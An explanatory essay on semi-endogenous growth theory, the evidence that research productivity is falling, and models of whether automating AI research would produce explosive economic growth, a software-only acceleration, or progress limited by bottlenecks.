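# "Ideas getting harder to find": what semi-endogenous growth theory says about the returns to automated AI research

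## Falling research productivity and the growth model that explains it

Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for about 150 years. Research effort has grown much faster since at least the 1930s, but income growth has not sped up. Economists say that ideas are getting harder to find, meaning that each further percentage point of technological improvement takes more research than the last. Semi-endogenous growth theory explains how growth continues anyway, using a family of models in which steady growth requires steadily growing research effort. Forecasters of AI progress have used the theory's central equation to ask whether progress would accelerate or peter out if AI systems did AI research.

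The best-known evidence comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the growth rate of a technology into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The equation is true by definition, because research productivity here means the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. It is useful because it lets us measure whether ideas are getting harder to find. Research productivity stays flat if a fixed number of researchers can deliver a fixed percentage improvement every year, and falls if that improvement takes more and more of them.

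For the whole US economy, the left side is the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital and the usual measure of an economy's technology. The right side is harder to measure because nobody has a good count of everyone who looks for new ideas. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in the working paper that preceded the article, start from the national accounts' figure for investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development (R&D) but also includes software, books, music and films. They divide this spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result is roughly the number of skilled people the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers.

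Dividing research spending by wages matters because research budgets grow partly from scientists' pay rising along with everyone else's. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2018), in a slide presentation of the paper, point out that a measure in plain dollars would show research productivity falling even in an economy where a team of fixed size produced constant growth. Dividing by wages also partly adjusts for talent, because a better-paid researcher counts for more than a lower-paid one.

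### What the measurements show

Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the effective number of researchers in the United States rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while TFP growth fell by somewhat less than half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. Most of that drop comes from the rise in research effort. The slowdown in growth contributes less than a factor of two, so the finding would hold even if the slowdown were a measurement error. In the 1990s, TFP growth recovered faster than research effort rose, so research productivity increased slightly before falling again.

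Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years (around 35% growth a year), is the clearest single case. Bloom and colleagues added up the R&D of Intel, Fairchild, Texas Instruments and about thirty other firms, using patents to estimate how much of a conglomerate's budget went to semiconductors. By 2014 the same doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Research productivity falls on every measure they try, but the size of the fall depends heavily on how they measure R&D and output. In the slides, the multiple is 8 with a narrower count of R&D, 26 with a broader one and 347 for Intel alone, and only 5 to 11 when they replace transistor density with the chip industry's TFP.

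For farming, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares yields per acre with research on each crop. Research productivity fell most for corn, dropping 52-fold from 1969 to 2009 as research on better seed rose 23-fold. The only series in which it rose is the one for cotton that includes research on pesticides and herbicides as well as seed. In that series, research effort rose only 1.7-fold over forty years, and research productivity grew by 1.3% a year. Counting seed research alone, cotton's research productivity fell by 3.4% a year.

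The evidence from medicine is less consistent. The number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year has shown little trend, while spending on drug research has climbed. According to the online appendix to Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), drug research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007 but partly recovered, leaving it down 5-fold by 2014. For cancer and heart disease, they measured productivity as years of life saved per scientific publication or per clinical trial. Heart disease research productivity fell 3.7% a year per publication and 7.2% per clinical trial. Cancer research productivity fell 5 to 6% a year per clinical trial but only 0.6% per publication, and it rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that in some fields ideas may get easier to find before they get harder.

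Case studies can be unrepresentative, so "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also compares US listed firms' R&D with their growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker. Among 469 firms tracked across three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold and research productivity, measured by sales, fell 9.2-fold. Research productivity rose at about 12% of those firms. The firm data are cruder than the paper's other data, because sales can rise for reasons unrelated to any invention and the sample excludes decades in which a firm shrank. Relaxing that exclusion reduces the decline to between 6-fold and 8-fold.

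In a 2020 follow-up cited by the blog Nintil, Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States and also found research productivity falling.

### Romer's model, and Jones's repair

The standard growth model of the 1990s assumed that research productivity stays constant. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. A constant research workforce therefore produces constant percentage growth for ever, and a permanent subsidy that enlarges the workforce raises the growth rate permanently. Jones objected in 1995 that the data contradict this. On Romer's assumption, a 23-fold rise in researchers should have raised an economy's growth rate 23-fold, for example from 2% a year to 46%.

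Jones's repair was to let research productivity depend on how much people have already discovered. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, restates the result, the idea production function, which turns research effort and existing technology into new technology:

growth of A = θ × A^(−β) × S^λ

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and θ is a constant that sets the scale. Economists first used the equation for TFP. They have since applied it to computing hardware, farming and medicine, according to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for estimating the equation.

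The exponent β measures diminishing returns to ideas, that is, how fast research productivity falls as technology improves. Romer's model is the case β = 0. With β = 1, a doubling of technology halves the growth that a given team can produce. With β = 3, it cuts that growth to an eighth. (Some writers work with the absolute increase in A instead of its growth rate, and use an exponent φ that equals 1 − β.)

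The exponent λ measures returns to parallel effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers working at the same time make progress twice as fast. If they duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1, and at λ = 0.5 doubling the workforce speeds up progress by only about 41%.

Steady growth follows in two steps. First, take the growth rate of both sides of the equation. The right side changes at a rate of λ × (growth of S) minus β × (growth of A). Second, if technology grows at a constant rate, the left side does not change, so these two terms must cancel:

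growth of A = λ × (growth of S) ÷ β

The economy also tends towards this rate by itself. If technology grows faster than that, research productivity falls more quickly than research effort rises, and growth slows until the two rates match.

To estimate β, Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 and divide the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which the technology improves. For chips, that is about 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. For the economy, β is 3.1 in the published article and 3.4 in the 2017 working paper. Bloom and colleagues also tried two other wage series, one of which allows for the chance that less talented people now go to college. These gave 2.5 and 2.6 for the economy and still 0.2 for chips. A fair reading for the economy is therefore about 3, perhaps a bit less.

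Chip research effort grew by about 7% a year, so the steady-growth formula gives 7% ÷ 0.2 = 35% a year, the rate of Moore's Law. Research effort in the whole economy grew by 4.3% a year, which gives TFP growth of 4.3% ÷ 3.1, or about 1.4% a year. Actual TFP growth over the period averaged slightly more, around 1.6%, because growth began above its steady rate and drifted down.

Chips have by far the mildest diminishing returns of any case with a positive estimate of β, even though research productivity has fallen faster in chips than in the economy at large. It fell faster because firms added researchers so quickly that chips improved a great deal, and the small drop in productivity that came with each improvement added up.

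The returns to research, r, equal λ divided by β. This ratio is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With λ = 1, r is about 0.3 for the economy, so doubling all the research ever done would raise TFP by about 25%. For chips, r is 5, so doubling cumulative research doubles density five times.

| Technology | Change in research productivity per year | β | r, if λ = 1 |
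|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | −5.1% | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Chip density | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn, seed research only | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.1 |
| Soybeans, seed research only | −7.3% | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | −3.3% | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| Cotton, seed research only | −3.4% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | +1.3% | −0.9 | no diminishing returns |
| Listed firms, by sales | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

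Setting λ to 1 is a convenience. Bloom and colleagues say that economists have no agreed value for it and that readers can rescale the results for the value they prefer. The choice affects r much less than it affects β. A history of steady growth lets us estimate only the ratio of technology's growth to effort's growth, which is r. Someone who thinks λ is really 0.5 should therefore halve β as well, which leaves r unchanged. The same is true of the statement that the United States must double its research effort about every 13 years to hold growth constant.

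### What happens when research effort stops growing

If the number of researchers levelled off, growth would continue at the same rate in Romer's model but fade in Jones's. In Jones's equation, the growth rate after t years is its starting value divided by (1 + β × starting growth × t). For an economy growing at 1.4% a year with β = 3.1, the growth rate would halve in about 23 years. The rate of chip progress, starting from 35% a year with β = 0.2, would halve in about 14. Technology would never stop improving, but each doubling would take longer than the one before. Bloom and colleagues call this a "Red Queen" prediction, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. They suggest that slower growth in research effort may already have contributed to the weak productivity growth of recent years.

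A one-off increase in research, by contrast, raises growth only temporarily, and how long the boost lasts depends heavily on β. Suppose a country permanently moves a larger share of its people into research, and growth jumps from a steady 1% to 2%. Jones calculates that growth takes 14 years to fall halfway back if β = 3, and 203 years if β = 0.2, which is so long that it makes little practical difference whether the boost is temporary or permanent.

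The share of people in research cannot rise above 100%, so in the very long run the number of researchers can keep growing only if the population does. Jones accepts this, but he estimates that population growth has contributed only 0.3 percentage points of the roughly 2% a year by which US income per person has grown since the 1950s. A rising share of people doing research contributed 0.7, more schooling 0.5, and the rest came from higher employment and from putting people and capital to better use. These figures are rough by his own account, but if they are about right, most of modern growth has come from one-off shifts that eventually run out, and growth could slow a lot unless something other than people starts doing the research.

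### Is the finding right?

Clancy's review *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, published by the OECD, found considerable consensus on what the data show, despite a heated debate about what they mean.

The oldest reply came from growth theorists in the late 1990s, who argued that a richer economy makes more kinds of things, so its growing number of researchers is spread over a growing number of products. Research effort and research productivity per product might therefore both be flat. Economy-wide totals cannot settle this, so Bloom and colleagues studied corn, chips and individual firms. Within each of those, research effort rose steeply and growth did not. They acknowledge that all the extra effort may still have gone into improving existing products, while a constant number of researchers invents entirely new ones as successfully as ever. But they find it hard to see why research would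 fail to expand in the one area where its productivity has not fallen, and that seems right to methodologists on either side who accept that research money follows returns.

In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, Brad DeLong asked why constant *percentage* growth should be the benchmark. By that measure, a researcher who adds as much to the world's technology as her predecessor did counts as less productive, simply because the total has grown and her contribution is a smaller share of it. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, remarking that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

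DeLong's objection undermines the phrase "harder to find" for chips, but mostly not for the economy as a whole. The difference depends on β. When β is below 1, the absolute gain per researcher rises over time even as the percentage gain falls. Chips fit this case, since a researcher today adds vastly more transistors to a chip each year than one did in 1971. When β is above 1, the absolute gain shrinks too. With the economy's β of 3.1, the absolute gain in TFP per researcher fell to roughly a twelfth of its 1930s level. The objection also doesn't affect the medical results, because "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measured those in drugs and years of life saved, not percentages.

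A newer criticism concerns the link between ideas and growth. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a fixed percentage improvement in productivity and infer the number of ideas from the growth rate, so anything else that slows growth will look like a shortage of ideas. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) measured the step from research to ideas separately from the step from ideas to growth, using Census records on all US private employers from 1977 to 2021 matched to their patents.

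They found no decline in the first step, from research to ideas. Patents per inflation-adjusted R&D dollar rose across all firms. This ratio fell among listed firms, which earlier work had relied on, but measures that adjust for patent quality rose even there. Firms' patenting also became more responsive to their own R&D. A 1% increase in R&D was associated with 0.26% more patents in the late 1970s and 0.48% more by the 2010s. In the second step, from ideas to growth, firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship held steady or strengthened. The deterioration came from factors common to all firms, which lowered growth regardless of what the firms invented, especially after 2002.

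If a patent is a fixed addition to the stock of knowledge, rising patents per research dollar would be compatible with any β below 1 but not with 3.1. That is a strong assumption, because patents cover only some ideas, and Fort and colleagues grant that the unpatented ones may matter more for growth and may be getting scarcer. They also allow that the common drag might reflect weaker spillovers, with firms learning less from each other's inventions, which would still be a problem with ideas. Even so, their results make the economy-wide β look much less like a measure of how hard ideas inherently are to find. The results have little bearing on the chip estimate, where the output is transistor density and few steps separate an idea from the growth it produces.

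Falling research productivity may have other causes. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that good ideas have become harder to sell. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* suggests that the way we organise research may be to blame. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may be spending more on "defensive" R&D to protect their market position, and Ekerdt and Wu point to the changing mix of people who become researchers.

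All of these explanations imply that θ, which the model treats as a constant, has been falling. A falling θ and a high β both reduce research productivity, and aggregate data are not enough to distinguish them. If bad institutions had lowered θ by 2% a year, β would account for only about 3 points of the 5.1% yearly decline, and the economy's β would be about 1.9 instead of 3.1. The difference matters little while research grows at its historical pace, but it matters in a sudden surge, because institutional decay takes decades to accumulate, whereas diminishing returns set in as fast as discoveries are made. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the work of Fort and colleagues, that if the obstacle lies between ideas and growth, adding researchers, whether human or AI, does not remove it.

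## The case that automated research speeds up progress

In Jones's model, growth lasts only as long as research effort keeps growing, and until now that has required more people to do research. Those who expect AI to speed up progress mostly accept the model, including its diminishing returns. They argue that once AI systems can do research, progress would itself increase the number of researchers.

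The argument comes in two versions, which people often confuse. In the economy-wide version, a growing economy spends part of its output on more AI workers and the chips, power stations and factories they need. In the software-only version, the number of chips stays fixed, and better AI software gets more research out of them. The economy-wide version can work with an r as low as the US economy's 0.3, while the software-only version needs an r above 1.

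### More output, more people, more ideas

The economy-wide version of the argument starts from long-run history. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, asked whether world output might grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate, at some point before 2100. He calls this explosive growth. The growth of world output has sped up over the past 10,000 years. On the rough estimates that Davidson uses, it first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred.

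Growth theorists explain the acceleration with a feedback loop. When food was scarce, a better plough or crop produced more food, so more children survived, and the larger population had more ideas. Economists call an input "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because people can invest output in building them, and for most of history labour was accumulable too.

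From about 1880, families in rich countries had fewer children even as incomes rose, a change known as the demographic transition. More output now raised incomes instead of population, which broke the loop. Growth stopped accelerating around then and settled at a roughly constant rate.

Davidson then imagines that a company announces robots able to do any job a human can do, for less money. Anyone with money could add to the labour supply by buying robots. More output could again lead to more labour, restarting the old loop with AI workers in place of children.

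The historical evidence for the loop is weaker than the theory. Davidson's best evidence is Michael Kremer's 1993 comparison of five regions that lost contact with one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by initial population, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance. But there are only five data points, and Eurasia may have had better plants and animals to domesticate. Davidson also concedes that the ancient data are so poor that growth could have been flat from 5000 BCE to 1600, with a single jump around the Industrial Revolution. That would weaken the historical case considerably but matter less to the prediction about AI, because models built to explain only the twentieth century also predict acceleration once machines can replace workers.

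### Why steep diminishing returns don't stop the economy-wide loop

Davidson argues that the economy's β of about 3 does not rule out an explosion, because the models he relies on already include such steep diminishing returns. Once research is automated, research effort would grow with output rather than at the pace of the human population. Its growth would keep accelerating, which can more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

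Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give the shortest version of the algebra. Suppose that AI can do every job, so that output can buy every input, workers included. Call the combined stock of these inputs K and write

output = A × K^d

where A is technology, as before, and d measures returns to scale. (Erdil and Besiroglu's own symbol for d is β, and they write φ for the β of Jones's equation.) If d is 1, doubling all the inputs doubles output. There is a simple reason to expect a value near 1: someone who builds an exact copy of every factory, and staffs it with copies of the same workers, should get twice the output. The designs need no copying, since any number of factories can use the same one.

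Now double K and double cumulative research as well. The extra inputs multiply output by 2^d. The extra research doubles technology r times, which multiplies output by 2^r. Together they multiply it by 2^(d + r), so output more than doubles if

d + r > 1

The growth rate of K depends on how much the economy invests relative to the K it already has. If output rises faster than K, a constant savings rate increases K by a larger percentage each year, and growth accelerates.

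With d = 1, any r above zero satisfies the condition. For the US economy, where r is about 0.32, doubling all inputs would multiply output by 2.5. With corn's r of 0.1, output would still slightly more than double. Diminishing returns slow the acceleration, but at the US value of r, d would have to be below 0.68 to prevent it, for instance because land or energy was scarce and nobody could produce more of it. Erdil and Besiroglu think such limits are unlikely to take effect soon enough to prevent acceleration, because humanity uses only about a thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth.

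The same condition explains why growth isn't accelerating now. Today output can buy machines but not people, so d is roughly capital's share of income, about 0.4. Adding 0.32 gives 0.72, which is too low to meet the condition. In Davidson's own version of the model, research also uses capital, and growth accelerates only if capital's share reaches about 0.75.

Davidson also considers whether steeper diminishing returns, rather than the demographic transition, ended the historical acceleration in growth. In the models he reviews, for any β from 0.5 to 3, growth accelerates if output can produce more labour and stays steady if it can't. The change in fertility is therefore enough to explain why the acceleration ended, though he is unsure it is the whole explanation.

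The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones consider a harder case for Davidson's position, in which AI automates research completely but making goods still requires people. Adding machines then does little for output, so d is effectively zero and r has to exceed 1 by itself. The economy's r is far below that, so growth would eventually slow even with fully automated research. Davidson accepts this result but replies that growth would still surge while AI was taking over research. He also argues that automated researchers would probably find ways to automate the production of goods, which is the reply he finds most convincing. His third reply is that β seems to be far lower for chips and AI software, the technologies that matter most for making AI workers, than in the economy at large.

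Erdil and Besiroglu add an argument for faster growth that doesn't depend on new ideas. They put the hardware cost of one AI worker at about $15,000, based on one estimate of the computation a human brain performs and chip prices at the time. If each AI worker were as productive as the average American, an economy that saved a fifth of its output could grow by more than 30% a year just by building more of them. The calculation is rough and leaves out the cost of robot bodies. If the brain performs ten times as much computation, which is within the range of expert estimates, the result no longer holds at those prices, though falling chip prices would restore it.

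In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) likewise report that growth surges more easily than they expected in GATE, a detailed model of AI automation built at the research institute Epoch AI.

### How confident the two reports are

Neither report treats explosive growth as the expected outcome. Davidson put its chance this century at a little over 10%, based on a chance of over 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a chance of over a third that it then causes explosive growth. An appendix to the same report puts the chance of explosive growth at about 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu judge explosive growth by 2100 to be about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all jobs. They consider any figure below 20% unreasonably low, but they warn against high confidence either way, because the prediction applies growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has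 tested them.

Davidson also finds stagnation highly plausible. The United Nations expects population growth to slow over the century, so the same theory that permits an explosion predicts that growth will fade unless AI can replace researchers. On this view, the steady 2% growth of the past 150 years is the hardest long-run outcome to justify, though he still gives it about a one in four chance of lasting until 2100.

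### The software-only loop

Building an economy of AI workers would take years because it requires new chip factories and power plants. A software-only speedup needs no construction, so it could happen much faster. The main statement of this argument is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who had by then shifted focus from the whole economy to AI research.

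Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software. Let A now stand for the quality of that software, measured so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research work. Research labour is then

S = compute × A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

growth of A = θ × A^(−β) × (compute × A)^λ

Because θ and compute are both constant, this simplifies to

growth of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

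Better software makes the next improvement harder to find (−β), but it also supplies more researchers (λ). As A rises, growth speeds up if r, which is λ divided by β, is greater than 1, and slows down if r is less than 1.

The equation also shows how quickly progress would accelerate. Each time A doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take only 3.4 times as long as the first. If the first took six months, A would reach infinity in the model after about 20 months, which is hyperbolic growth. With β = 2 instead, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the growth rate falls toward zero.

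| r, with λ = 1 | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for all doublings, in multiples of the first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.4 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 1 | no limit: steady exponential growth |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | no limit: growth slows |
| 0.5 | 2 | no limit: growth slows |
| 0.32 | 4.4 | no limit: growth slows |

A lower λ with the same r makes both acceleration and slowdown more gradual. At r = 2, for example, all the doublings together take 6.3 times as long as the first when λ = 0.5, compared with 3.4 times when λ = 1. But as long as r stays the same, changing λ doesn't affect whether progress explodes or fizzles out, because that depends only on r, the ratio of λ to β.

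This is also Erdil and Besiroglu's condition with d = 0. When the chips are fixed, nothing accumulates to offset diminishing returns, so r alone must exceed 1. Results for the economy-wide loop therefore don't carry over to the software-only loop. The US economy's r of 0.3 doesn't refute a software explosion, because it measures a different technology. The finding that diminishing returns can't stop the economy-wide loop doesn't support a software explosion either, because diminishing returns determine whether the software-only loop can produce one.

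Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with AI researchers who write papers. One AI writes a paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so that the same chips can run two AIs. If the next two doublings take six and eighteen papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates whenever the papers needed for a doubling grow less than twofold each time, because the number of AIs writing them doubles.

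Automating AI research could make progress fast for a while even if it later slowed. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months. They expected full automation to shorten this to perhaps a month or two, since the chips that train a leading AI system can then run a very large number of copies of it. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year before progress slowed markedly. If r were 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days, and the model implies infinitely many doublings within three months. In practice r would fall as software approached physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those are.

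The outcome then depends on the value of r for AI software. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual way to estimate it, which is to compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. If algorithms have improved faster, r is above 1. Eth and Davidson think it probably is, though the data leave this quite uncertain.

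### Joining the two loops

In reality chips would not stay fixed while AI software improved, and AI would not take over every job at the same moment. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine the two loops in a model where AI can automate different shares of the work in different sectors. Growth becomes explosive if

f_Y + f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H + f_A × r_A ÷ (labour share) > 1

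Each f is the fraction of tasks that AI performs in one sector: f_Y in producing goods and services, f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research and f_A in research on all other technology. Each r is the returns to research in the corresponding sector. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers.

To see where the condition comes from, suppose the supply of AI labour rises by 1%. Research effort on hardware then rises by f_H percent, which eventually makes chips better by f_H × r_H percent, and better chips can run more AI workers for the same money. Software research adds f_S × r_S percent in the same way. In goods production, output rises by f_Y percent once ordinary capital has caught up, and the extra income pays for more chips. Other research raises TFP by f_A × r_A percent. Output rises by more than this because a more productive economy also builds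 more machines, so this term is divided by the labour share. The four terms add up to the percentage increase in AI labour that results from the original 1%. If the total is more than 1%, each round of growth is larger than the one before.

Davidson and colleagues use an r of about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for TFP, with a labour share of 0.6. If AI automates the same fraction of tasks everywhere, that fraction is multiplied by 1 + 1 + 5 + 0.53, or about 7.5, so the threshold is 13%. Automating 20% of hardware research alone would be enough. Software research alone would need to be about 100% automated, because its r is right at the threshold of the software-only loop. Automating half of software research and a tenth of hardware research would also be enough, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.

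Growth would rise well before the threshold. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, says that automating 8% of tasks in every sector would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

The threshold is low largely because of hardware, which supplies two thirds of the 7.5. Hardware's r of 5 comes from the history of Moore's Law, when researchers could build new factories and test new chips as they went along. If the true figure were 2.5, the threshold for equal automation would rise from 13% to 20%. If AI couldn't help with hardware research at all, the threshold would be 39% of tasks in the other three sectors. Both are still far short of full automation, so a large error in the chip estimate would undermine a forecast based on the exact figure of 13%, but not the qualitative result.

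Just above the threshold, output could still take decades to run away. In simulations where AI suddenly takes over a fixed share of tasks, output becomes infinite after about 16 years if the share is 15%, and after about 9 years if it is 20%. Another of the paper's simulations starts from recent trends in AI progress and assumes that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in every other sector. The terms then add up to about 1.3, and output becomes infinite within six years.

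That simulation leaves out bottlenecks. It assumes that the tasks only people can do never hold back the rest, however abundant AI labour becomes and however few people there are to do them. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks would weaken the feedback, but argue that AI could offset this by taking over new tasks quickly enough.

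## The case that progress fizzles or speeds up only modestly

Bottlenecks are the main reason many economists doubt that automated research would lead to runaway growth. These doubts support quite different predictions, though, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others:

- AI progress fizzles. Automation speeds up AI research for a while, then diminishing returns or a scarce input slows it down again.
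- AI progress is fast but GDP growth is modest. AI systems become extremely capable, while the economy grows by perhaps 4 or 5% a year.
- AI progress accelerates without reaching a singularity. Growth rates keep rising, but technology never becomes infinite at a finite date.

### Tasks that still need people

The economist William Baumol noticed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Their products become cheap, and spending shifts to whatever is harder to improve. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this to AI and conclude that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" rather than on what machines do well.

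Benjamin Jones, reviewing Davidson's 2021 report, gives the example of an Illinois farmer who in 2018 harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine harvester. Such machines have little effect on GDP today, because farming has shrunk from about half of the economy to a couple of percent. Computing is an even better example. Aghion and colleagues put the increase in computing speed since the Second World War at a factor of about 10^11, but economic growth did not accelerate.

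How tightly the remaining human tasks limit everything else depends on the elasticity of substitution. Suppose AI can do research tasks that account for 90% of research costs, while people must do the other 10%. Measure each kind of labour relative to its starting level. At an elasticity of 0.5,

research output = 1 ÷ (0.9 ÷ AI labour + 0.1 ÷ human labour)

As AI labour grows without limit, the first term in the brackets goes to zero and research output approaches a ceiling of 10. The ceiling is lower at an elasticity of 0.3 and disappears at an elasticity of 1.

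| AI labour | Research output, elasticity 0.3 | Research output, elasticity 0.5 | Research output, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 9.2 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 9.9 | 501 |
| Unlimited | 2.7 | 10 | Unlimited |

In this model, a tenfold increase in research effort would speed up progress only temporarily, because diminishing returns would slow it again while effort was stuck at the ceiling. If software efficiency was doubling every six months before the boost, and β and λ are both 1, progress would return to its old pace in about eight months, by which time software would be ten times as efficient.

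The ceiling rises if researchers whose work AI has taken over can move to the remaining tasks. Ten times as many people would then be doing the last 10% of the work, and the ceilings would be 27 and 100 instead of 2.7 and 10. This generously assumes that any researcher can do any of the remaining tasks.

There is a decent argument that the elasticity is below 1, at least for the economy as a whole. As Aghion and colleagues point out, if it were above 1, people would not be essential, and accumulating ordinary machines would already have produced explosive growth without AI. This argument gives little information about the exact value, and even less about the value within AI research.

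Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links" and use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so doing all of it infinitely well would raise GDP by less than 2%. They assign roughly a third of all work to cognitive labour, and doing all of that infinitely well would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

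They also simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over more tasks in both research and production. If machines keep improving at the pace seen across US private business, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If every machine improves as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the work. The numbers come from a March 2026 draft and may change.

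The slow scenario is slow largely because Jones and Tonetti fit it to the history of automation, which they measured by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. They estimate that machines have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that figure drops to 0.1. A system that can do most office work might also spread much faster than tractors and spreadsheets did. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) makes this argument and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow.

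### How fast the human share must shrink

A fixed set of human tasks puts a ceiling on research, but the set can change. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the United States would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since 1950 if machines had improved as they did but had taken over no new tasks.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues rely on continued automation in their reply to bottlenecks, and the algebra of Aghion and colleagues gives a simple version of how fast the human share must shrink. When AI labour is abundant and people concentrate on the tasks that remain,

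effective research effort = researchers × (human share)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Each time the human share halves, effective research effort rises fourfold at σ = 0.5, or 2.7-fold at σ = 0.3.

If the share of research tasks not yet automated shrinks at a steady rate, growth becomes faster but does not keep accelerating. If AI took over 5% of the remaining tasks every year, effective research effort would grow by about 10% a year at σ = 0.5. Dividing that by the economy's β of 3.1 gives a lasting increase in TFP growth of about 3 percentage points.

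For growth to accelerate, better technology has to speed up automation itself. Each doubling of technology makes the next one harder, so research effort must rise by more than a factor of 2^(1/r) to compensate. That happens if

halvings of the human share per doubling of technology > (1 − σ) ÷ r

With r = 1.2 and σ = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.42, so the human share has to halve at least once for every 2.4 doublings of software. The software-only loop also needs r above 1, because AI labour must keep up on the tasks AI does.

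If people must always do some tasks, the condition eventually fails. Suppose the human share of tasks never drops below 1%. Effective research effort then peaks at 10,000 times its starting level with σ = 0.5, or about 700 times with σ = 0.3, and after that progress slows. Permanent human tasks therefore rule out endless acceleration, but a very large surge could still come first. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* similarly argues that automation within less than ten years could produce a burst of explosive economic growth even with substantial bottlenecks.

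Nobody has measured how quickly the human share of research falls as AI improves. The last tasks to be automated may well be the hardest. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He expects large gains only after AI has taken over the vast majority of such tasks.

### Ideas beyond AI's reach

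The software-only loop relies on running ever more copies of AI researchers, which help much less if they all miss the same ideas. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot in an orchard that picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches. Both work at METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. If q is the share of ideas within the agent's reach, then

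ideas left = q × e^(−human search − AI search) + (1 − q) × e^(−human search)

More AI search shrinks only the first term. With q = 0.4 and no human effort, even unlimited AI search leaves 60% of the ideas undiscovered.

Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a professional could in a week to a month. Running the agent twice doesn't double the progress, because the first run has already found the easier improvements. Each new generation of agents therefore brings a jump in progress that soon levels off.

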